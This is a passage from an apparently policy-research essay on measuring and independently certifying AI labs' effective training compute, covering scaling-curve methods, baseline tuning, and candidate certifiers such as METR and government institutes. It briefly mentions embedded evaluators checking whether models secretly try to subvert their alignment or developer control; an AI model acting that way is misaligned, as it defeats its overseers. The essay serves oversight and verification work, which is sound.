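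If two labs trained on the same data, equal losses on the shared text would be good evidence of equal performance on other tasks, even with different architectures. If they trained on different data, their models could have equal losses on that text and still perform differently elsewhere. The relationship between loss and performance doesn't show how much compute either lab needed, so calculating a multiplier also requires a separate curve of loss against compute.

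Some differences in data have no compute equivalent. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that models trained mostly on English gain less and less on code as they improve on English, and their predicted loss on code levels off well above what training on code would achieve. A reference recipe that uses mostly English text might never match a lab's model on code, and the CEG function would be undefined in that case.

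### Equivalent FLOP from benchmark scores

An analyst without the labs' cooperation can use public benchmark scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) defines a model's "f-equivalent FLOPs" as the training compute that a model from a reference family f would have needed to match it. The method requires the reference family's training compute, but not the measured model's.

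"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" uses the scores of 77 open base models on eight benchmarks. A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others, so the paper could compress each model's scores into three numbers. It used principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first number, roughly general ability, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and all three together captured about 97%.

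The next step is to choose a task and fit weights β that turn a model's three numbers, S, into one capability value for that task:

P = β · S + α

Within a family of models that share a recipe, P rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Ruan and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 as the reference family and fitted

P = w × log(C) + b

Solving for C gives any other model's equivalent compute:

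log(equivalent FLOP) = (P − b) / w

For example, if the Llama 2 line passes through P = −1 at 1e23 FLOP and P = 0 at 1e24, a model with P = 0.5 has an equivalent compute of 3.2e24 FLOP. The ratio of two labs' equivalent compute depends only on the slope w and the difference between their P values.

Ruan and colleagues published predictions of task performance in May 2024 and later tested them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with good results. This shows that the three numbers capture something general about ability, but it is weaker evidence for the conversion into FLOP, because Llama 2 had only three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) from which to estimate w. For a current frontier model, the result is the compute needed to train a hypothetical, enormous Llama 2. Choosing a different task also changes β and therefore the equivalent compute.

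*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used a similar conversion the following year, with one capability number instead of three. Its estimates varied several-fold depending on which model family was the reference, so anyone using equivalent FLOP to compare rivals should choose the family and the tasks before seeing the results. The method's main advantage over comparing losses is that it can include the effects of post-training.

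### How tuning changes the answer

If the labs train a reference recipe, someone must choose its settings, such as the *learning rate*, which controls how much each training step changes the network's weights. A poorly tuned reference makes every other recipe look more efficient.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect for optimizers. Papers introducing new optimizers often report speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, the usual baseline. Many of those papers used AdamW settings from OpenAI's GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters.

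Wen and colleagues then compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they changed one setting at a time, keeping any change that clearly helped, until no further change did. To calculate a speed-up, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of training data and used it to find how much data AdamW would need to match the new optimizer's loss.

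| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up | Speed-up over well-tuned AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2x | about 1.3x at 0.1 billion parameters, 1.1x at 1.2 billion |
| Soap | 1.4x | about 1.3x at 0.1 billion parameters, 1.1x at 1.2 billion |
| Mars | 2x | under 1.2x on average for this type of optimizer |
| Cautious AdamW | 2x | under 1.2x on average for this type of optimizer |
| Sophia | 2x | not significant below 0.5 billion parameters |

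No optimizer was more than about 1.4x faster in any of the main comparisons. Soap's original claim came closest to the measured result, and its developers were among the few who had tuned their baseline separately.

The new method needs tuning too. Qiu and colleagues used a similar setup but different rules for adjusting the settings as models grow. With their rules, the optimizers Muon, Soap and Shampoo stayed about 1.4x faster than AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled Muon's settings by rules that suit AdamW, its advantage fell below 1.1x at the largest size. Two careful teams can therefore disagree by about 1.3x over one component of a training recipe, at a scale far below the frontier.

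A comparison between two labs is more reliable if they share a reference curve. If each lab trains its own copy of the baseline and lab A tunes its copy so badly that it needs twice the compute, only lab A's multiplier doubles. With a shared curve, the same mistake doubles both multipliers and leaves their ratio unchanged. The labs should therefore pool their reference runs and use the better result at each scale.

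Pooling doesn't help if both labs tune the reference well at some scales and badly at others. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are especially sensitive to their settings. When they tried to fit a scaling curve to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they saw no curve with 4 combinations of settings at each size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256.

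In a random search, 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team would need about 37 random tries at the smaller size and 10 at the larger one to have a 95% chance of at least one such result, but the smallest models train in under an hour on one chip.

A curve is too steep when only its small models are poorly tuned. If the reference curve is too steep, the formula above understates the gap between the labs. If a lab's own curve is too steep, its recipe seems to improve faster with scale than it does, so a lab could benefit from training its small models badly. Nezhurina and colleagues warn about such misleading slopes. They tuned their own recipe at 1.3 billion parameters and used the same settings at every size, so their smallest reference models may be poorly tuned.

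### AlgoPerf's rules

AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms, is a working example of how to limit this kind of advantage. A working group at MLCommons, an engineering consortium, designed it and argued in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) that progress had stalled because researchers had no convincing way to compare methods.

Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report the first results. The organizers fix the models, datasets, hardware and target scores for eight tasks, including translation and speech recognition. Entrants control little besides the training algorithm, and the organizers measure how long it takes to reach each target.

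In the main contest, each entrant submits one range of settings for all tasks. The organizers try five combinations from that range and keep the fastest. They do this five times and take the median. A second contest allows no outside tuning, so any time an algorithm spends adjusting itself counts as training time.

The organizers also test algorithms on modified versions of most tasks, such as a model with a different activation function. An algorithm that fails on the modified version gets no credit for the original, which discourages entrants from tailoring their algorithms to known tasks.

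Ten teams entered 18 algorithms. The winner of the main contest, a version of Shampoo, was on average about 28% faster than a tuned baseline. No entry reached the target on every task, and the baseline failed on one image task. The newer results in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) include a language model with a fixed architecture.

AlgoPerf can't rank labs, because it deliberately excludes differences in architecture and mostly excludes differences in data. Its repeated trials, unfamiliar task variants and limits on tuning would still be useful in a comparison that includes those differences. Scoring also took little compute compared with training a large model. All the entries together took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight older Nvidia chips, or roughly 394,000 chip-hours. GPT-4.5 took at least 86 million chip-hours on much faster chips, based on Epoch AI's estimate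 of its hardware.

### A minimal protocol

A protocol for two labs could combine these rules with the lessons about tuning. The run counts below are rough choices, not an established standard.

1. Before training starts, both labs agree on a reference recipe (including its dataset and tokenizer), the method for counting operations, and the formula for fitting curves. They also freeze their own recipes.
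2. Each lab trains three combinations: the reference recipe on the reference dataset, its own recipe on the reference dataset, and its own recipe on its own data. It trains each combination at six scales, from 1e18 to 1e23 FLOP.
3. All combinations get the same number of tuning runs at each scale, with settings drawn from ranges submitted in advance. Only finished runs count, because Wen and colleagues found that optimizers can swap places late in training.
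4. The labs repeat the best run at each scale up to 1e22 FLOP twice, with different random starting points. They pool their reference results and investigate if their copies differ by more than the repeats do.
5. They score every model on text published after step 1, in several categories with weights fixed in advance, and calculate loss per byte.
6. They use the runs up to 1e22 FLOP to predict the loss at 1e23, and then compare the prediction with the actual run.
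7. They report each lab's effective compute and the ratio between the labs at every scale, for each category of text and for both training datasets. Each ratio comes with an interval that reflects variation between repeats, the choice of text samples and uncertainty in the fitted curve. They also report the prediction error from step 6.

For one combination, the compute would be:

| FLOP per run | Tuning runs | Repeats | Total FLOP |
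|---|---|---|---|
| 1e18 | 256 | 2 | 2.6e20 |
| 1e19 | 128 | 2 | 1.3e21 |
| 1e20 | 64 | 2 | 6.6e21 |
| 1e21 | 16 | 2 | 1.8e22 |
| 1e22 | 4 | 2 | 6e22 |
| 1e23 | 1 | 0 | 1e23 |

That adds up to about 1.9e23 FLOP per combination, or 5.6e23 for a lab's three. As a rule of thumb, an H100 chip performs 1e21 FLOP per month, so a lab would need about 560 chips for a month. The total is roughly 0.2% of the 2.5e26 FLOP estimated for GPT-4.5, and newer frontier runs are probably larger. Engineers' time and the risk of exposing a secret recipe may well be a bigger obstacle for a lab than the chips.

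The protocol covers only pretraining. To include post-training, the labs would need to add a benchmark comparison such as equivalent FLOP.

### Extrapolating to the frontier

The protocol's weakest point is the gap in compute between its largest run and a frontier model. A run of 2.5e26 FLOP is 2,500 times larger than one of 1e23. If the ratio between two labs changes with training compute C as C^0.1 and the protocol doesn't detect this, the measured ratio will be wrong by 2.2x at the larger scale, about as big as the usual gap between leading labs.

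Small errors in predicted loss also become large errors in compute. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to low-compute training runs and used them to predict the loss of high-compute ones. Its own formula was off by an average of 0.6%, compared with about 2.3% for the standard formula from the *Chinchilla* paper. At an exponent of 0.05, those errors correspond to about 13% and 59% in compute. In *ArchSpace* (2026), a curve fitted to small runs overpredicted the loss of every longer run, by about 1% on average, or roughly 22% in compute.

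The optimizer studies show how much extrapolations can differ. Wen and colleagues' curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, while Qiu and colleagues found no sign of Muon's advantage shrinking in models of up to 1.4 billion. Before either study appeared, Moonshot had trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, using a version of Muon. That shows the method works at scale, but measuring the multiplier would require a matching AdamW run.

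According to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), most improvements shift a scaling curve without changing its steepness, so their multipliers should carry over to larger runs. Mixture of experts may be an exception.

It would be safest to treat the ratio at 1e23 FLOP as the measurement, because the labs would have trained all the recipes at that scale. Davidson's old-scale comparison has a similar advantage. Any ratio for frontier models would be a forecast based on that measurement. Adding a 1e24 run for each combination would raise a lab's total compute for the comparison to about 1.4% of GPT-4.5's estimated compute, and would reduce the error caused by a C^0.1 drift from 2.2x to 1.7x.

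## Who could certify a lab's effective compute

Even if two labs compared themselves honestly, outsiders would see only the announced ratio and would have little reason to trust it. Someone without a stake in the result would have to check the runs behind it. No organization does this today. The nearest precedent is a 2025 review in which METR saw one lab's estimate of its effective compute but couldn't verify it.

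### What a certifier has to see

A certifier would need the chip records behind the lab's training compute, covering teacher models and synthetic data as well as the main run.

The certifier would also need the individual training runs behind the baseline's scaling curve, not just the fitted line. Those runs would have to include any left out of the fit, because a lab could train twelve baseline models, fit its curve to the worst six, and provide genuine training logs for only those six.

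It is harder to check how well the lab tuned the baseline. Logs show which settings the lab tried, but not whether better ones exist. The certifier could look for better settings by retuning the baseline at one or two scales. If it quickly finds settings that need 1.5x less compute than the lab's, the lab's multiplier is at least 1.5x too high at that scale.

Finally, the certifier needs results on tests that the lab hasn't trained on. It should choose the tests after the lab has frozen its model, and run them itself. Results also depend on the software around the model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face (a company that hosts open models), that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Labs guard a model's weights, the numbers that training produces,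 more closely than almost anything else, but Solaiman added that reproducing a test may require access to them.

### The 2025 review

In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Part of its case was that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. As evidence, Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how much it had scaled up effective compute.

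METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that when METR asked about the calculation, Anthropic first shared a small amount of information about its method. Anthropic later explained how it had estimated its compute multipliers, and said whether Opus 4's final score on a programming benchmark fitted extrapolations from early in the model's reinforcement learning. METR still could not directly verify the estimates.

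Anthropic left the estimate out of the public version. METR thought this was appropriate because the details would plausibly help competitors. But METR wrote that this estimate and some details about Opus 4.1 were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment.

METR's experience with another question shows why a certifier has to follow up. Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. This seems to have been an honest mistake, and a lab could easily make similar ones when estimating a multiplier, which can depend on dozens of runs. METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published, and a single interview would offer little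 protection against a lab that meant to deceive.

The estimate only had to rule out a large jump between two of Anthropic's own models, so a twofold error might not have changed the conclusion. An error that size could reverse the ranking of two closely matched labs.

### How incentives bend the figure

A lab benefits from a low effective compute figure if it has promised restraint while it is ahead, and from a high one if it is raising money. It can have both motives at once, and it can produce either figure through its choice of baseline.

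Suppose a law makes a lab wait before using any new model with at least 4x the effective compute of its last one. The lab trained its last model on 4e25 FLOP with its old recipe. It trains the new one on 1e26 FLOP, with a recipe 3x as efficient as the old one. The new model's effective compute is 3e26 FLOP, 7.5x the last model's, so the lab has to wait.

Suppose the lab retunes the old recipe and makes it twice as efficient. Against this better baseline, the new recipe's multiplier is only 1.5x, so the new model's effective compute is 1.5e26 FLOP. If the lab still counts the last model as 4e25 FLOP, the increase is 3.75x and there is no wait. This comparison is wrong because the 4e25 figure comes from the curve before the retuning. On the retuned curve, the last model is worth only 2e25 FLOP, and the increase is 7.5x again. A certifier would catch the mistake by placing both models on the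 same curve.

The lab can quote investors a level of effective compute and leave out the increase. If the recipe from two years ago needs four times as much compute as the old one, the new recipe is 12x as efficient as the two-year-old recipe, and the lab can announce an effective compute of 1.2e27 FLOP. That figure is correct, but its size depends mostly on how old a baseline the lab picked.

Labs already face choices like this when a number falls near a threshold. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than 2x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators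 in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The wording mattered because one way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for AI to double the rate of progress.

METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace shows how much an analyst can change a result without altering any data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on its internal capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Other choices of analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. An analyst could defend 1.4 to stay below a doubling or 2.9 to impress investors. These figures are rates of progress, not effective compute, but calculating a multiplier involves at least as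 many choices.

Modest claims can also be self-interested. DeepSeek described its V4 model as three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Looking weak might help a Chinese lab avoid tighter export controls, although a stronger reputation would help it win customers. The claim may also be DeepSeek's honest estimate.

To remove much of the temptation to misreport, the certifier should choose the baseline instead of the lab, and the lab should have to give regulators and investors the same figure. Exaggerating that figure would then bring the lab under stricter safety rules, and understating it would cost the lab money. The law in the example would also have to name someone other than the lab to decide whether a model had passed the 4x threshold.

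### What technical verification can prove

Some researchers have worked on how an inspector could check a training run without trusting the lab. The best-known design is in Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which was about verifying rules on large training runs, possibly between countries. It has three parts:

1. AI chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model weights in their memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
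2. The developer keeps enough information about each run, such as the data, settings and intermediate models, to show how training produced those weights. The inspector can rerun a short stretch of training and check that the result matches.
3. Governments track the supply of advanced chips, so that nobody can train a large model on chips that inspectors don't know about.

The inspector can check a random sample of chips rather than all of them. If a hidden run used 10% of a lab's chips, a random sample of 30 would have a probability of 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%, of including at least one chip used in that run.

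*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent verification approaches, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programs for whistleblowers. Many of the technologies don't exist yet or still need serious testing.

If such a system worked, it could confirm how much compute a lab used. It could also confirm parts of a multiplier, because the baseline runs are training runs too. An inspector could establish that the lab trained 40 baseline models, each with the settings in the log, and didn't leave out any large runs. Small runs would be easier to hide, since they use few chips.

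But none of this would show that 40 attempts were enough to find good settings, or that the baseline's curve continues in the same way at a thousand times the compute. The lab could also have chosen poor settings on purpose without falsifying any logs.

An example with made-up errors shows how little a perfect count of operations would help. Suppose a lab's effective compute is uncertain by a factor of 1.1 because of its compute records, 1.4 because of the baseline's tuning and 1.5 because of extrapolation. If the errors are independent, their logarithms combine as

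ln(total error) = √((ln 1.1)² + (ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.5)²)

which gives a total error of about 1.71x. With perfect compute records it would be 1.69x.

The argument for chip-level verification is stronger for limits on raw compute, where only the number of operations matters. For effective compute, a certifier would reduce the error more by focusing on the baseline than on the chips.

### The lab and outside estimators

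Here is how the candidates compare today:

| Candidate | Access to efficiency data | Relevant skill | Independence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab itself | Complete | High | None | Complete, but selective |
| Epoch AI | Public data and some early access to models | High | Fairly good | High |
| METR at Anthropic | Broad | High, with few staff | Disputed | Conclusions, with redactions |
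| OpenAI's four assessors | Not in the stated scope | Mainly in alignment and monitoring | Disputed | With redactions and delays |
| UK and US government institutes | By agreement with labs | High for testing models | From labs, though not from national interests | Limited |
| EU AI Office | Legal power to demand some of it | Untested on this question | Good | Limited by trade-secret rules |
| Professional auditors | Whatever the contract allows | High for records, low for training | The client usually pays | Depends on the contract |

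A lab's own figure is still useful, especially if publishing it disadvantages the lab. In November 2026 OpenAI released the losses of 13 of its models, the same data that showed the recent acceleration in pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern. He proposed that developers compare themselves by *perplexity*, which is loss in another form, and base shared safety standards partly on it.

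OpenAI measured the losses on text from its own codebase, which rivals presumably can't see. Even if Anthropic published its models' losses on its own code, the two sets of numbers would not be comparable. OpenAI's models may also be unusually good at predicting code written in OpenAI's style. The proposal therefore needs a third party to hold the test text and score every lab's models on it, which would be a large part of a certifier's job.

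In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it a good candidate for one such measure. He also quotes a commenter who preferred it to raw compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from gains in compute efficiency.

Epoch AI can publish what it likes, and its staff have more experience with this kind of estimate than almost anyone, but it can't certify a multiplier when it has seen neither the recipe nor the baseline. It works mostly from public information, and for closed models it often has to infer even the training compute from benchmark scores. Its estimates could still be a very useful check, because a lab would have to explain a certified figure that was far from Epoch's.

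### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He described this as the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and training processes. He did not include measuring which company is ahead among their tasks, although a commitment to slow down might well depend on it.

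Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that METR had started work. According to EconoTimes, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

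METR does seem to have access to efficiency data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR says that, for the assessment it published in November, it received metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, and scores for internal models. METR also saw forecasts for a future model. This is most of what a certifier would need, except for the baseline runs and the ability to repeat them.

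Publishing is the bigger problem. Anthropic gives compute and training information as its example of commercially sensitive material, so METR could probably publish its verdict on a multiplier but not the multiplier itself. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

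OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) who will evaluate the alignment of models, safeguards and monitoring systems. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI doesn't list training efficiency in the scope.

The assessors' own announcements suggest that they would have little reason to ask for a scaling curve. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception.

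OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the program falls short of the promise but welcomes it as a voluntary step with credible partners. Unequal access is itself a problem for comparing labs, because a certifier with deep access to Anthropic and shallow access to OpenAI would have a precise figure for Anthropic but could only guess at OpenAI's.

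Under its agreement, Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". A certifier would benefit from the same right, because it could then say publicly that the lab had refused its request for the discarded baseline runs.

### Whether such evaluators are independent

The harshest criticism of this model comes from Gyges (2026), who argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and close ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if it were held to the legal standards for accountants.

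According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for its recent assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. METR has also run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it doesn't depend on any one lab for access.

METR has also publicly criticized Anthropic. In its November review, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In the spring, METR (2026) published its original review of another Anthropic risk report and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to change the public report to match.

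A comparison between rivals requires stricter independence than a safety review does. Evaluators who know one lab's staff much better, or have spent months in its offices, could unintentionally skew the ratio of effective compute in that lab's favor. The ratio may still come out about right if they are equally friendly with both labs.

The staffing complaint is also stronger here. METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and included around fifteen interviews. That is enough effort to review a lab's data, but retuning a baseline and training it at several scales would take hundreds of chips and engineers who have done such work before.

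Anthropic's policy offers a second route. Anthropic says that since version 3.2, in force from April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request external reviews of the company's Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. The trust helps choose Anthropic's board and has no financial stake in the company, so its approval makes it harder for management to pick a friendly reviewer. But the review covers whatever is in the Risk Report, and nothing in the update requires Anthropic to include a multiplier or compare itself with a rival.

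Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) argues that evaluators should try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by a developer, as auditors do in other industries. The paper is about models that secretly work against their developers, but the same format could help with effective compute, because a lab would have to commit to a statement that could turn out false, such as "our new model has less than twice the effective compute of any released model".

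### Governments and auditors

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models for their governments. They have technical staff, can handle secret information and don't need a lab's money. But their access to unreleased models has depended mainly on agreements with the labs. Testing a model's abilities is also different from checking how efficiently a lab trained it. A headline in Transformer about the "broken state of government evals" suggests that even the testing has had problems.

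In 2025, CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that DeepSeek's lagged behind. It didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation because the model weights were public. But a government that wants its own country's companies to win may not be a neutral judge, and Chinese readers had little reason to accept CAISI's result as final. A joint certificate from two governments with different interests would be more convincing than one from either alone.

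Unlike the other candidates, the EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand information. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes training compute, training time and key design choices. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to enforce this requirement. It can request documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

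The office could obtain compute records from two rivals under the same rules, which no voluntary arrangement guarantees. Getting a multiplier would be harder, because developers don't have to measure their recipes against a baseline and the office can request information only to enforce the Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research and development before release, where a lab's lead often is. The office must protect trade secrets, which limits what it could publish but might make labs more willing to cooperate. It can draw on outside expertise, and METR already gives it technical assistance.

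Professional auditors are the least developed option. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to make outside audits of leading AI companies routine. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from one close to today's limited outside testing to one strong enough to support a treaty between countries that don't trust each other. A certified comparison between rival labs would need a level well above the lowest, because each lab has a reason to mislead and neither would take the other's word.

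An accounting firm would be good at certifying raw compute, because it can trace chips, power bills and cloud invoices, but it would know little about whether a learning rate was sensible. Auditors also have a conflict of interest because the companies they audit usually pay them, though licensing and legal liability limit this problem in accounting. The most practical arrangement may be for auditors to check the compute and machine-learning specialists to check the baseline.

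Public funding would help with both jobs. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes.

### Certifying without publishing the curve

A rival that saw a lab's scaling curve could estimate how good the lab's next model will be and how much copying the recipe would help. The settings behind the curve would save the rival months of experiments. Labs will therefore resist any process that might expose the curve, and some of that resistance is reasonable even on safety grounds, because leaked efficiency gains would speed up every lab.

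A certifier could see both labs' data and publish only a ratio. There is some precedent for rivals trusting one organization with their secrets. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, though METR was studying the risk from misaligned AI agents, not efficiency.

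Announcing only the ratio between two labs' effective compute can still reveal each lab's figure to the other. If lab A knows that its own effective compute is 2e26 FLOP, and the certifier announces that A has 1.6 times as much as lab B, then A knows that B has 1.25e26 FLOP. If A also has a good estimate of B's training compute, say 5e25 FLOP, it can calculate that B's multiplier is 2.5x. Everyone else learns only the ratio, but A is the party B most wanted to keep this information from.

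The certifier would reveal less by saying only whether A is more than 2x ahead, but repeated answers would still narrow down the ratio. If everyone initially believes the ratio is between 1/4 and 4, a 16-fold range, one question about the middle of the range narrows it to 4-fold, a second to 2-fold and a third to about 1.4-fold. The labs should therefore fix the threshold and the number of questions in advance.

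Measurement error is a bigger problem for yes-or-no answers. If A is really 1.5x ahead and the measured ratio has a typical error of 1.5x, the certifier has about a 24% chance of wrongly reporting a lead of more than 2x. The certifier therefore needs a third possible answer, "too close to call". The next table shows when it could answer yes or no to the 2x question with 95% confidence.

| Typical error in the ratio | "Yes" if the measured lead is above | "No" if it is below |
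|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 2.7x | 1.5x |
| 1.5x | 3.9x | 1.03x |

With the larger error, a certifier would have to answer "too close to call" for most pairs of leading labs, because their efficiency probably differs by only 2x or 3x at ordinary times. A commitment that depends on the answer should specify what happens in that case. The cautious choice is to treat a lab as ahead unless the certifier can rule that out.

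Cryptography could remove the need to show anyone both figures. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could learn which of them is richer without revealing their wealth, and showed that they could do it by exchanging encrypted messages. Two labs could compare their effective compute in the same way and learn only who is ahead. Either lab could still enter a false number, so someone would have to check each figure, but each lab could use a separate certifier who never sees the other lab's data.

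The simplest way to protect the labs' secrets is for both labs to accept a public reference recipe, whose scaling curve is also public. To place a lab's model on that curve, the certifier only has to score the model on new text, which it can do on the lab's own machines. The certifier doesn't need the lab's own recipe, scaling curve or training compute. Training compute matters only for splitting effective compute into operations and a multiplier.

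This is close to Pachocki's proposal, with an outsider holding the text. It would cover only pretraining, and the certifier would need access to base models, which the leading American labs rarely release. The certifier would also have to assume how steep the reference curve is at a scale where nobody has trained the reference recipe. The same gap in loss corresponds to 1.6x in compute if the exponent is 0.1, but almost 2.7x if it is 0.05. The certifier could avoid that assumption by publishing only which model has the lower loss, which would show who was ahead on the chosen text but not by how much.
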